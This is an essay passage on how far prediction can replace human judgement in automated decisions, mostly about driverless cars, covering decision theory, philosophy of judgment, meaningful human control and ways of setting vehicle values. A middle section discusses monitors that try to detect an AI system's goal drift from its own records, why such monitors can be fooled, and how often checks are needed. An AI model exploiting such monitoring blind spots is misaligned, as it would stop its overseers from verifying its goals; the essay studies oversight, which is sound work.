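A decision-maker can ignore how much worse one mistake is than the other only when the prediction is certain. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with card fraud. A bank that is sure a payment is honest approves it, and needs to know the cost of each mistake only when it is unsure. Even when it is sure, the bank still has to rank the outcomes. Predictions about pedestrians at the kerb cannot always be certain, because some pedestrians have not yet decided what to do when the car has to start braking.

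### When every action harms someone

Better prediction helps at the kerb because one of the two actions usually turns out to be harmless. Suppose instead that a car's brakes have failed on a narrow street. If it goes straight, it has a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and if it swerves, it has a 60% chance of hitting a cyclist. The choice depends on which collision would be worse, and it would still depend on that if better sensors raised both estimates to 100%.

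The forecast would help if it showed that the cyclist was about to turn off the road, because swerving would then harm nobody. Better prediction can also prevent such dilemmas by giving the car earlier notice, but it cannot determine whose injury should count for more in those that remain. Milder dilemmas are common. Braking hard on a wet road protects the pedestrian but puts the passengers and the driver behind at some risk. A more precise estimate of each risk only makes the trade-off more explicit.

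### Valuations that can be stored

The basic model assumes that whatever a person learns about payoffs is lost once the decision is made, so each new decision needs fresh thought. That may be realistic for a chief executive considering a merger, but it describes braking poorly, because the same question comes up millions of times. If a team spent 1,000 hours settling *C* and *H*, and its cars then passed 100 million pedestrians at the kerb, the team would have spent about 0.04 seconds of thought per pedestrian.

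Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss automation, which they describe as encoding judgement in a machine's behaviour. They think driverless vehicles are possible because it is "relatively straightforward to describe" what a vehicle should do in different situations. The car then uses prediction to identify which situation it is in.

Judgement is still valuable in this case, and in the first table it was worth twice as much with the machine as without it. But people supply it at the design stage, and neither the passenger nor anyone monitoring remotely has to supply it again during the drive. The theory explains why an automated car needs human values, but on its own it gives little support to the idea that the car needs a human overseer at run time.

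Stored values can go out of date. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, agrees that organisations seldom know their payoffs, and adds that people change their behaviour in response to a prediction system. Fraudsters adapt to a bank's software, and applicants to a university's admissions criteria. Pedestrians might similarly step out more freely once they learn that driverless cars always stop. That would change both the forecasts and the number of stops a given threshold produces. Data from before the change cannot show how people will behave after it, so somebody has to revisit the design.

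### Can stored judgement keep up?

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that something could be improved. An automated system needs both specified in advance, and in the paper's model it can at best match what a person would manage on the spot.

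Small shortfalls can compound. If a designer keeps improving a product until they run out of ideas, and has an 80% chance of finding each further improvement, the product gets four improvements on average. An automated system that is 10% less likely to find each one has a 72% chance each time and makes about 2.6 improvements on average, which is 36% fewer.

The economists derive a "paradox of tool improvement" from this. Better tools may make full automation less attractive, because it then has to outperform people who have become more productive. Their example is the telephone company AT&T, which took nearly a century to automate call switching fully.

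The argument is weaker for driving, for three reasons. First, an emergency stop is a single decision, so a handicap cannot compound over repeated rounds. Second, in the paradox, the human's tools improve while the automated system stays the same, whereas the same advances in AI usually improve both. Third, a valuation that engineers settle calmly may be better than one a driver makes while late, angry or drunk, which the model rules out by assumption. In their 2018 paper, the economists conceded that human judgement has biases and that less of it might improve many decisions.

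The 2025 paper also identifies a new limit on complementarity. People put in less effort when they have a good tool, and if they cut back so much that results don't improve, payoff judgement stops adding to the tool's value. In the paper's example of a doctor with an AI assistant, the doctor puts in less effort but diagnoses still become more accurate, so this limit isn't reached. Under other assumptions about how effort affects success, people cut back just enough to leave their success rate unchanged, and the only benefit is saved effort. In a hospital, that would help the staff and perhaps the budget without making patients safer.

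### Is an unfamiliar situation a matter of judgement?

The model's weakest point for safety-critical work is its definition of judgement. In most of the theory, judgement means valuation, but in the 2018 paper Agrawal and colleagues also include intuition and the use of analogies in unfamiliar situations, which is closer to situational judgement. A theorem about the value of knowing payoffs does not show that people will remain better than AI at recognising unfamiliar situations.

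Goldfarb addressed the question in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*. One of the hosts, Seth Benzell, described a system that had learned that umbrellas mean rain and then encountered the Hong Kong protests, where people carried umbrellas as a political symbol. He suggested that recognising the change in context must take judgement. Goldfarb called it a prediction failure. In his view, people use judgement to decide how much that failure would matter, and whether to pay for a better forecast or insure in some way against a bad one.

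The other host, Andrey Fradkin, thought a modern reasoning model would handle the umbrellas better than many people, since it could check the weather, read the news and might even decide for itself how much checking was worthwhile. Goldfarb replied that as long as the model is imperfect, someone has to decide how to act given its remaining errors, and that a system that is right 99.99% of the time might need different precautions from one that is right 99.9999%.

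That reply keeps the theory consistent, but if understanding an unfamiliar scene is prediction, people should do it only for as long as they do it better than machines. Goldfarb also admitted that he had not foreseen how quickly language and computer code would become prediction problems, while self-driving vehicles took longer than he and his co-authors had expected. Those errors are a reason to be cautious about any fixed list of tasks that machines cannot learn, including predicting people's values from their choices.

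For now, people may also contribute information that the machine lacks, a role the basic model leaves out. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares human decisions with those of several AI models. Every model had useful information that the people had not used, amounting to at least 20% of the total available, but the human decisions also contained information that every model lacked. Having such information is not enough, however, and Byun and Wilder (2026) observe in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people routinely fail to benefit from useful AI predictions. They prove that a person can guarantee an improvement when human and machine errors are negatively correlated, so that the machine tends to err in one direction when the person errs in the other.

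### Designing the machine around the person

The main result of *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) is that the most accurate program may be the wrong one to build if a person will check its output. For example, a doctor reviewing 100 scans might be able to correct any mistake on 80 easy ones but be unable to check the 20 hard ones. One program gets all the easy scans and half the hard ones right, for a score of 90. Another gets 64 easy scans and 16 hard ones right, for a score of 80. After the doctor corrects the easy scans, the first program's score is still 90, but the second's rises to 96. Without the doctor, the first program is better, so a designer has to know whether anyone will check the output before choosing between them.

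Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole job. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If perception is 80% reliable and the decision that follows is 90% reliable, together they are 72% reliable. Raising the decision to 95% adds four percentage points. If a machine first raises perception to 99%, the same improvement adds about five. People can also spend the time they save on their remaining tasks, and may get better at them.

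Here, as in the original model, automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable. But the rest may later be automated too, and the extra value may go to a different person. Goldfarb said in the Justified Posteriors interview that an organisation that chooses an AI supplier delegates much of its sense of what matters to that supplier. He added that because AI spreads its builders' judgement so widely, a few companies could end up with "extraordinary power". For example, the engineers at a driverless taxi company choose how to balance needless stops against collisions. Their choice affects every pedestrian the taxis pass, most of whom have never been customers.

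## The view that some human judgement can never be removed

According to the economists, people keep the parts of a decision that nobody has yet built into a machine, and those parts may keep shrinking. Other writers hold that some human judgement must remain however well machines predict. They draw on the philosophy of mind, the ethics of weapons and mathematical logic, and they do not all defend the same kind of judgement.

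### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation by a system that does not understand what its symbols are about. Judgment is deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Someone with judgment knows that a belief can differ from the world, revises the belief when it does, and cares about getting it right. Smith wrote that computers "don't give a damn". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who quotes these lines in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), thinks they are still true of today's chatbots, which in her view have no self for which anything is at stake.

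Lucy Keer's review, *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), describes one of Smith's examples. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith complained that the computer cannot distinguish the stick you meant from whatever happens to be in the slot.

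This is weak as a claim about what machines can do. A programmer can make the computer read the stick's serial number and stop if it has changed. A trickster with a lookalike stick and a forged serial number would defeat that check, but the lookalike would fool most people too. Smith could reply that the programmer was the one who cared which stick it was, and the computer still does not. That reply is plausible, but it shifts the question from whether the machine gets the right answer to whether it can be responsible for that answer.

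Smith's distinction can support either claim. One is a claim about performance, that machines without judgement will fail at tasks that need it. Smith was "terrified" that people would rely on reckoning systems in such situations, and Mitchell argues that AI still cannot reliably deal with whatever lies outside its training. This forecast about situational judgement is hard to test. Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as feats of reckoning. If every new success counts as reckoning, none can count against the forecast. Testing it would require a criterion, set beforehand, for which tasks need judgement, and Smith's book gives none.

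*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates this view and has a similar problem. It describes a language model's judgement as "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context", a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and concludes that the model does not weigh truth or consequences. But a description of how a system produces its output does not show how good the output is, just as a description of neurons firing does not show that people cannot weigh consequences. The software in the car at the kerb has no stake in the outcome, yet it brakes at a lower probability of a collision if its engineers count a collision as worse. Passengers have little reason to mind that a Waymo car does not care about a burning vehicle if the car reliably turns round when it meets one.

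Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised. People often fall short of it. Humans as a species are capable of judgment, but a drunk driver still drives worse than a machine. Deciding whether a person or a machine should drive requires knowing how often and how badly each fails, which can't be inferred from the capacity for judgment.

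### Who can stand behind an answer

The claim about standing is stronger. In the abstract of a talk, Smith (2017) distinguished ethical deliberation, which needs judgement, from ethical consequence, which does not. A reckoning system can therefore save or end lives without deliberating about them. In the terms used here, such a system may have the skill to act well, but it lacks the authority to decide what counts as acting well and cannot answer for the result.

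In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give a fuller argument for this. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who says the house is on fire without knowing that this is a reason to leave has not really asserted it. They add that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because the ideas of remorse and punishment do not apply to it. They infer that a machine cannot "stand behind" its words, and that its output justifies a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

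They admit that their reason for denying machines responsibility is controversial, since it depends on machines lacking the expressive faces and bodies by which we recognise each other's remorse. They think the rest of the argument works for anyone who agrees, for whatever reason, that machines are not moral agents.

A smoke alarm cannot be responsible for its warning, yet people are justified in leaving the building when it sounds. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, this must be because somebody designed, tested and sold the alarm and accepts responsibility for it. That person does not have to be there when it sounds. The same could be true of a driverless car, so long as someone accepts responsibility for its behaviour in advance.

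*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes what such an arrangement would need. The judgement must have an identifiable holder who can give reasons for it, and it must be possible to revise it in response to counterexamples or withdraw it. Several people may share the responsibility if others can tell who they are. Waymo's recall over the school buses comes close to meeting these conditions, and the company did not need an employee in each car to issue it.

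Smith went further, arguing that people should use reckoning systems only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every inferential step and every piece of data. Taken literally, this would rule out any car whose software learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, because nobody has examined every step. It would also rule out most human experts, who cannot list the steps behind their own decisions. It seems more reasonable to ask people to take responsibility for how the system behaves across the conditions in which they let it operate.

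Smith also left open whether machines could ever have judgment. Smith writes of an "understander—human, AI, whatever", and claims only that no current or proposed approach to AI leads to judgment. The argument therefore supports a role for people only as long as machines lack judgment, which could be a very long time but not necessarily for ever.

### Meaningful human control

The demand that a person answer for what a machine does has been most urgent in debates about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has no meaningful control over it.

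*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements that engineers could design for. It adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help an injured stranger may see the reason to help, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and sets two conditions for control.

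**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts or reasons had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies did not track the relevant facts. It looked for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well on those photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

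Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

A system can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose a town runs a driverless shuttle past a school and wants it to slow down when children are nearby. The shuttle does this reliably in all the circumstances in which the town uses it, so it meets the tracking condition. But the engineers who understand the shuttle think their responsibility ended when they delivered it. The town's transport manager accepts responsibility but has had no training and does not know when the shuttle might fail. No one both understands the shuttle and accepts responsibility for it, so it fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same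 split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

Now suppose that the manager has been trained, has access to the test results and still accepts responsibility, but the shuttle has learned to slow down for the yellow school bus that is usually parked outside when children are leaving. This meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, because the shuttle is responding to the bus rather than to the children, and will pass them at full speed on a day when the bus is late.

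Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because people can be responsible for something they set in motion earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also reject the view that a commander who follows NATO's existing targeting procedures is automatically in control, because a procedure can assign a duty to a commander who does not understand the weapon well enough to fulfil that duty.

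For driverless cars, tracking would mean obeying traffic law and some of the unwritten customs of the road. Engineers could achieve this partly by improving the software, and a town could help by giving the cars their own lanes, so that cars that cope badly with cyclists never meet them. Better prediction therefore makes the tracking condition easier to meet. How reliable the response must be is a value judgement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that each purpose should have a reasonable threshold.

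The tracing condition is different because it requires a human being by definition, so no improvement in the machine can satisfy it. It rests on the moral premise that when a machine kills someone, there should be a person who understood the risk and can answer for it. People who would accept a system in which nobody is answerable, as long as it caused fewer deaths, will reject that premise, and crash statistics will not change their minds.

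The condition is also vague in the cases where modern software makes it hardest to meet. A competent safety engineer can be "in the position to understand" a car's capabilities if that means knowing its test results and limits, but perhaps nobody can if it means explaining why the car took a particular path. Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon used knowingly in an unlawful attack may be under meaningful human control, since it does what its commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame.

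### What a system's own record cannot show

The most recent argument tries to prove that outside input is needed. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose goal was set by a "principal", the person or institution with the authority to set it. The system has drifted if it is pursuing a different goal. As it runs, it leaves an internal record of every input, state, output and log entry that it can read. A monitor has the task of certifying from this record that the system has not drifted, which requires the right verdict on every possible run.

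The proof is short:

1. Suppose that two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system has drifted in only one of them.
2. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict both times.
3. One of those verdicts is wrong, so the monitor cannot certify both runs correctly.
4. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because they all receive the same input.

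Li and colleagues illustrate this with a reference in a bibliography. The author, title, journal and year may all look right, but nothing in the citing paper shows whether the cited paper exists, so a person or a program has to search the literature. Another example is a coding agent that uses an alias to reach the service it is supposed to update. If the alias actually points to a different service that gives the same responses, the agent's record will look perfect. This is the same problem as Smith's USB stick, and it has the same remedy, a trustworthy way to identify the target.

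Driving could produce such pairs too. For example, a council might lower the speed limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h, but the new sign falls down overnight. A driverless car meant to obey the legal limit then passes at 50. Its record would be identical if the council had never changed the limit, so the record alone can't reveal the error, though the council's register of speed limits would.

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters the system. They say the proof is conditional, so anyone who applies it to a real system has to show that two such runs could occur there. Showing that people chose the goal is not enough.

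A second result concerns whether a system will always keep its goal. Imagine a system that runs another program in the background and switches goals if that program ever stops. Predicting whether the system will always keep its goal requires knowing whether the program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. So no algorithm can certify, for every system in a class that includes these, that the system will always keep its goal. The result has little bearing on tasks of limited length, such as a taxi ride. Li and colleagues point out that simulation can check the systems in their proof over any fixed, finite period.

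### How far apart to put the checks

If nobody can certify a system once and for all, somebody or something has to check it as it runs. Li and colleagues derive a rule for how often. They divide a task into steps, such as one round of editing and testing for a coding agent, and assume that each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, provided all the steps before it were correct. The chance that *L* steps in a row are correct is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. If the designer wants that chance to be no lower than a target τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

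*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so *L*\* is 13 steps. The guaranteed chance of 13 correct steps is 51%, and a fourteenth step would lower it to 49%. Raising *p* to 0.99 extends the stretch to 68 steps, while raising the target to 0.9 with *p* at 0.95 shortens it to two.

A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks, including one at the end. Li and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one check leaving an error in place is at most 3.83%. This assumes that the task starts in a correct state and that every check leaves correct work alone and has at least a 99% chance of finding and repairing an existing error. Each stretch then has a probability of at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or about 99.5%, of ending in a correct state, and the probability that all eight do is at least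 96.17%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how good the checker is. If checks repair 90% of errors instead of 99%, the bound rises from 3.83% to about 33%. If they repair half, as the doctor in the earlier example did, it rises to about 89%. That doctor also spoiled 5% of correct answers, a kind of error the formula leaves out. If checks repair 99% of errors but spoil 5% of correct work, and 51% of stretches reach the check without an error, the risk over eight checks is about 22%.

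A single check at the end of the 100 steps has a bound of only 0.99%, but Li and colleagues warn that the bounds alone cannot show which schedule is better. The 3.83% includes mistakes that slip past one check and are corrected later, while the 0.99% counts only those that remain at the end. The comparison is even less useful for a safety-critical task, because a check after a collision cannot undo it. In Li and colleagues' model, a step counts as correct only if it also avoids irreversible harm, and they call for checks before serious irreversible actions as well as at regular intervals.

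The formula also gives some support to those who want to remove human judgement. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, gets one in a million wrong, and must have a 99.9% chance of making no errors between checks. It needs a check every 1,000 decisions, or every 100 seconds. If it gets only one in a billion wrong, it needs a check about every 28 hours. Li and colleagues accept that as *p* approaches 1, checks can be spaced further and further apart.

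### Whether the missing input has to be human

The paper's title suggests a larger role for human judgement than its proofs support. A person who reads only the system's record cannot tell the two runs apart any more than a monitoring program can, because the records are identical. If they give the two runs different verdicts, they are guessing. Information from outside the record resolves the problem, whether a person or a machine obtains it.

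The limits on computation do not give people an advantage either. An anchor that could certify every system for an unlimited future would have to do something that no algorithm can. There is no good evidence that people can do this, and Li and colleagues concede that any claim that a person could fill this role "requires a separate argument".

Information can also come from an instrument. In the speed-limit example, the car could look up the council's register automatically. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, treats human judgement, search results and sensor readings as interchangeable sources of outside feedback. Li and colleagues also allow sensors, data and automated verifiers to serve as anchors. Even after a new sensor's readings are added to the record, someone may find a new pair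 of runs that it cannot distinguish, for instance because an attacker has forged the signal. Replacing the sensor with a person would not remove this problem, because people can also be deceived.

A more basic objection is that hardly anyone needs certification in this strict sense. It requires a correct verdict on every possible run, whereas regulators approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that serious failures are rare enough. Li and colleagues accept that statistical guarantees can be useful, and that an auditor can check samples of a system's work. These guarantees need outside information, because the auditor has to compare the samples with correct answers that did not come from the system. They also go out of date. For example, if the law changes while the streets look the same, a car may keep receiving familiar inputs and giving answers that are no longer right. This is a good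 reason to keep checking the system against the world, but it doesn't follow that a person has to do the checking.

Li and colleagues largely agree. For tasks such as checking a mathematical proof, where software can verify every output against a specification, they say that checks at run time can fall almost to zero and people can concentrate on whether the specification is right. They cite experiments in which a weaker but trusted AI model, with a limited number of human audits, made it safer to use a stronger, less trusted one. They class autonomous driving as a long, open-ended task. For such tasks they recommend checks at intervals, automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people, and human handling of exceptions. People can handle exceptions usefully only if they have enough time and information to act. Li and colleagues also keep a human signature where the rules require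 one.

### Setting and resetting the goal

Li and colleagues reserve for people, without exception, the authority to set the goal and to revise it. They call this a normative question, which neither proof addresses. The requirement follows from their choice to discuss AI that serves human purposes, since people or their institutions must be able to say what those purposes are. On this view, an AI system may analyse the options and recommend one, but its recommendation becomes the goal only when someone entitled to adopt it does so. Li and colleagues say it is for society to judge whether the right people hold that entitlement.

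This claim is much weaker than saying a person must watch the machine, but it still has practical consequences. People cannot use the authority once and then forget it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change a goal later. A person or group can lose control in this sense to AI that is far from superintelligent.

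Suppose a city decides that driverless taxis should leave cyclists more room, even if journeys take longer. The taxis may already predict every cyclist's path almost perfectly and may not have hit anyone for years. But if nobody in the city can get the software changed, it will still be designed for a goal the city has abandoned, and better prediction will only make the taxis achieve that goal more efficiently.

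## Can the values in a safety-critical choice be settled in advance?

A city that wants its driverless taxis to leave cyclists more room has to decide how much more, and what it would give up in return. Engineers can then build that decision into the software before the taxis go into service. If they can do this for every choice that matters, people need to make value judgements only at design time. Otherwise, someone may have to make them while the taxis are driving.

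### Where values enter driving

The best-known examples are dilemmas in which a car is certain to kill someone and its software determines whom. In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors chose which of two such crashes should happen. The survey collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

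Critics object that driverless cars will hardly ever face choices like those in the Moral Machine survey, as Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The survey also told participants exactly who would die, and sometimes their age or social status. A real car has only probabilities to work with, and seldom has such details about the people involved. The survey is good evidence that attitudes differ around the world, but a weak guide to what engineers should program.

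Most value choices in traffic are smaller and far more common. At a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, slowing down protects anyone about to step out but holds up traffic. A car that passes close to a cyclist saves its passengers time but puts the cyclist at more risk. A car stuck behind a double-parked van can wait and block the street, or cross a solid line to get past. Each choice matters little on its own, but a fleet makes such choices constantly. If passing closely adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious injury each time, a fleet that passes 100,000 cyclists a day this way will cause one extra serious injury every 100 days on average.

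### Written priorities

Germany tried to write its priorities down. Its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop, which set out 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under these rules, software must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. It must not choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, so the preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine results would be unacceptable in a German car, however popular it was. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

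An example from AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) shows how such priorities work. A dog runs into a quiet suburban road. The car can swerve into the path of an oncoming car that might make room, steer into the roadside barrier, or hit the dog. If the barrier would only dent the car, the car should steer into it, because the German priorities put a highly developed animal above simple property damage. If hitting the barrier would injure a passenger, the car should hit the dog.

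The car might estimate a 1% chance that the barrier injures the passenger and a 95% chance that the dog dies if the car goes straight on. The rules rank outcomes but do not set a probability below which a possible injury no longer outweighs an animal's almost certain death. Taken literally, they favour the passenger at any probability above zero, so the car could never brake hard for a dog when another vehicle is close behind.

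The commission acknowledged that "damage to property" could mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which might hurt far more people than the crash. It kept the priority of people over property anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases.

The commission was more cautious about choosing between one human life and another. It concluded that such decisions depend so much on the situation that nobody could program them in an ethically unquestionable way. However, a car in such a situation will still do something, even if it only brakes in a straight line, and that behaviour will follow from its design. The commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable if it lowered the risk to everyone equally, and compared this to compulsory vaccination. Its members could not agree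 on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all.

### A cost for every risk

A cost function can handle the probabilities that a ranking leaves out. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one that follows recommendations to the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The software generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk for each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm, scored from 0 to 1. The harm score depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex.

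The software then scores each path on four principles:

- **Overall risk:** the average risk across all road users should be low.
- **Equality:** the differences between their risks should be small.
- **Worst case:** the greatest possible harm should be small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** the risk to people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, counts for somewhat less.

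Delay and discomfort add to a path's score, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. The car also rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every alternative breaks a limit too.

The table applies the first two principles to an invented case in which a car comes up behind a cyclist. The risks are in millionths.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
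|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Pass widely, using the oncoming lane | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only the average counts, passing closely is better than passing widely, although the cyclist then bears all the risk. If equality has the same weight as the average, passing widely is better, with a score of 5 against 12 (lower is better). The two tie when equality has one-eighth of the weight. Staying behind is the safest choice, so the car will overtake only if the delay counts for more than 4 on the same scale. A limit of 10 millionths per person would rule out the close pass whatever the weights. The worst-case principle might still favour the close pass, because passing widely risks a head-on crash in the oncoming lane, which could be the most harmful outcome.

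The formula lets people argue about particular numbers, but they still have to choose those numbers themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, and left the real weights and the maximum risk to a social consensus that does not yet exist.

They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks, those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while those to the car were similar. Harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was also similar under both planners, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. That principle may be the hardest to apply, because a pedestrian who runs into the road could be careless or fleeing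 an attacker, and the car is unlikely to be able to distinguish the two cases.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A driver whom the car overtakes through a blind spot can't predict the car's next move as well as the planner can. Their own planner accounts for that driver's uncertainty, and they tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. Balancing everyone's perspectives, instead of considering only the car's, raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' perspectives produced the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. These percentages may not carry over to real traffic, because the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and the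 simulated drivers did not react to the car.

### Learning values from drivers

No team can decide in advance how bad every possible outcome would be. O'Reilly's *Predicting Judgment*, an extract from the book *Prediction Machines* by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, points out that new drivers soon learn to brake without making their passengers uncomfortable, and that Waymo's cars had to learn this too. Driving involves thousands of such decisions, and coding a judgement about each is impractical. The alternative is to train software to predict what a human driver would do.

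People often act differently from how they think they should. Imagine that 70 out of 100 drivers leave a cyclist one metre of room and the other 30 leave a metre and a half, but 80 of the 100 later say that drivers should leave a metre and a half. Software that learns to drive by predicting the typical driver will correctly predict one metre, and so will leave less room than most of those drivers think it should.

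People's behaviour also reflects both their values and their mistakes. Suppose a driver slows down only when there is more than a 10% chance that the cyclist ahead will swerve. By the same calculation as for the pedestrian at the kerb, the driver may be judging the risk accurately and counting a collision as nine times as bad as a needless delay. Or the driver may count a collision as 99 times as bad but mistake a 10% risk for a 1% risk. If engineers infer the nine-to-one ratio and combine it with accurate forecasts, the car will take risks that the second driver would have refused had they known the true odds. Better prediction could correct the second driver's mistake, but only if the engineers know that it was a mistake.

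Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, similarly objects that methods such as imitation often lack an explanation of why a car should behave as it does. What people buy is also a poor guide to how cars should behave. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research finding that passengers have a personal incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs. But the same people might well vote to ban such cars, since they are sometimes pedestrians.

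Engineers can correct for some of this by training only on careful drivers, but they then have to decide who counts as careful. They can also add explicit values to the training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving agent trained with penalties for high average risk, unequal risk and worst-case risk. Its designers weighted all road users equally, though they could have given pedestrians and cyclists extra weight. This was also a value judgement, which the agent did not learn from anyone's driving.

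### Asking people

If behaviour is a poor guide, engineers can ask people what they value. *What should AI see?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2023) did this for software that labels camera images. Such software normally picks the most probable label, so if it gives a 51% chance of road and a 49% chance of a person, it reports road. This treats all mistakes as equally serious. The researchers asked 520 people how serious different mistakes were, on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000 times as bad as mistaking a car for a bus, and received 5,045 answers.

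The survey randomly assigned each participant to answer as a passenger or as someone outside the car. Those outside rated mistaking a person for drivable road at about 324,000 on average, while passengers rated it at about 55,000. Women's average rating was about 447,000 and men's was about 40,000. Because the roles were assigned at random, the gap between passengers and outsiders probably comes from the role itself, and the same person might give a different rating in each role.

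Chan and colleagues then put the answers into a vision model and ran it on 500 street scenes. The table shows the share of people it overlooked within the car's braking distance.

| Costs used | At 50 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All confusions equal (the usual rule) | 18.9% | 11.0% |
| Answers given as outsiders | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| Answers given as passengers | 13.5% | 9.4% |

Both sets of answers did better than the usual rule but led to more false sightings. With the passengers' answers, 85.0% of the image area the model labelled as people actually showed people, down from 88.2%.

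The model overlooked more people on the road when it used the outsiders' answers than when it used the passengers', even though the outsiders had rated this error as much more serious. Only the ratios between ratings affect the labels, and the outsiders had also rated some false sightings as very serious. Their average ratings imply that, when choosing only between a person and a vehicle or bicycle, the model should be 70% sure before it labels something a person. The passengers' averages imply 50%. This difference may explain the result, which the outsiders are unlikely to have intended.

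Participants found the survey challenging, and one wrote that they got a sense of what to rate more or less strongly only while answering. Chan and colleagues do not recommend putting the numbers into cars. They also tested a single camera system, while a real car can check its camera data against radar or lidar.

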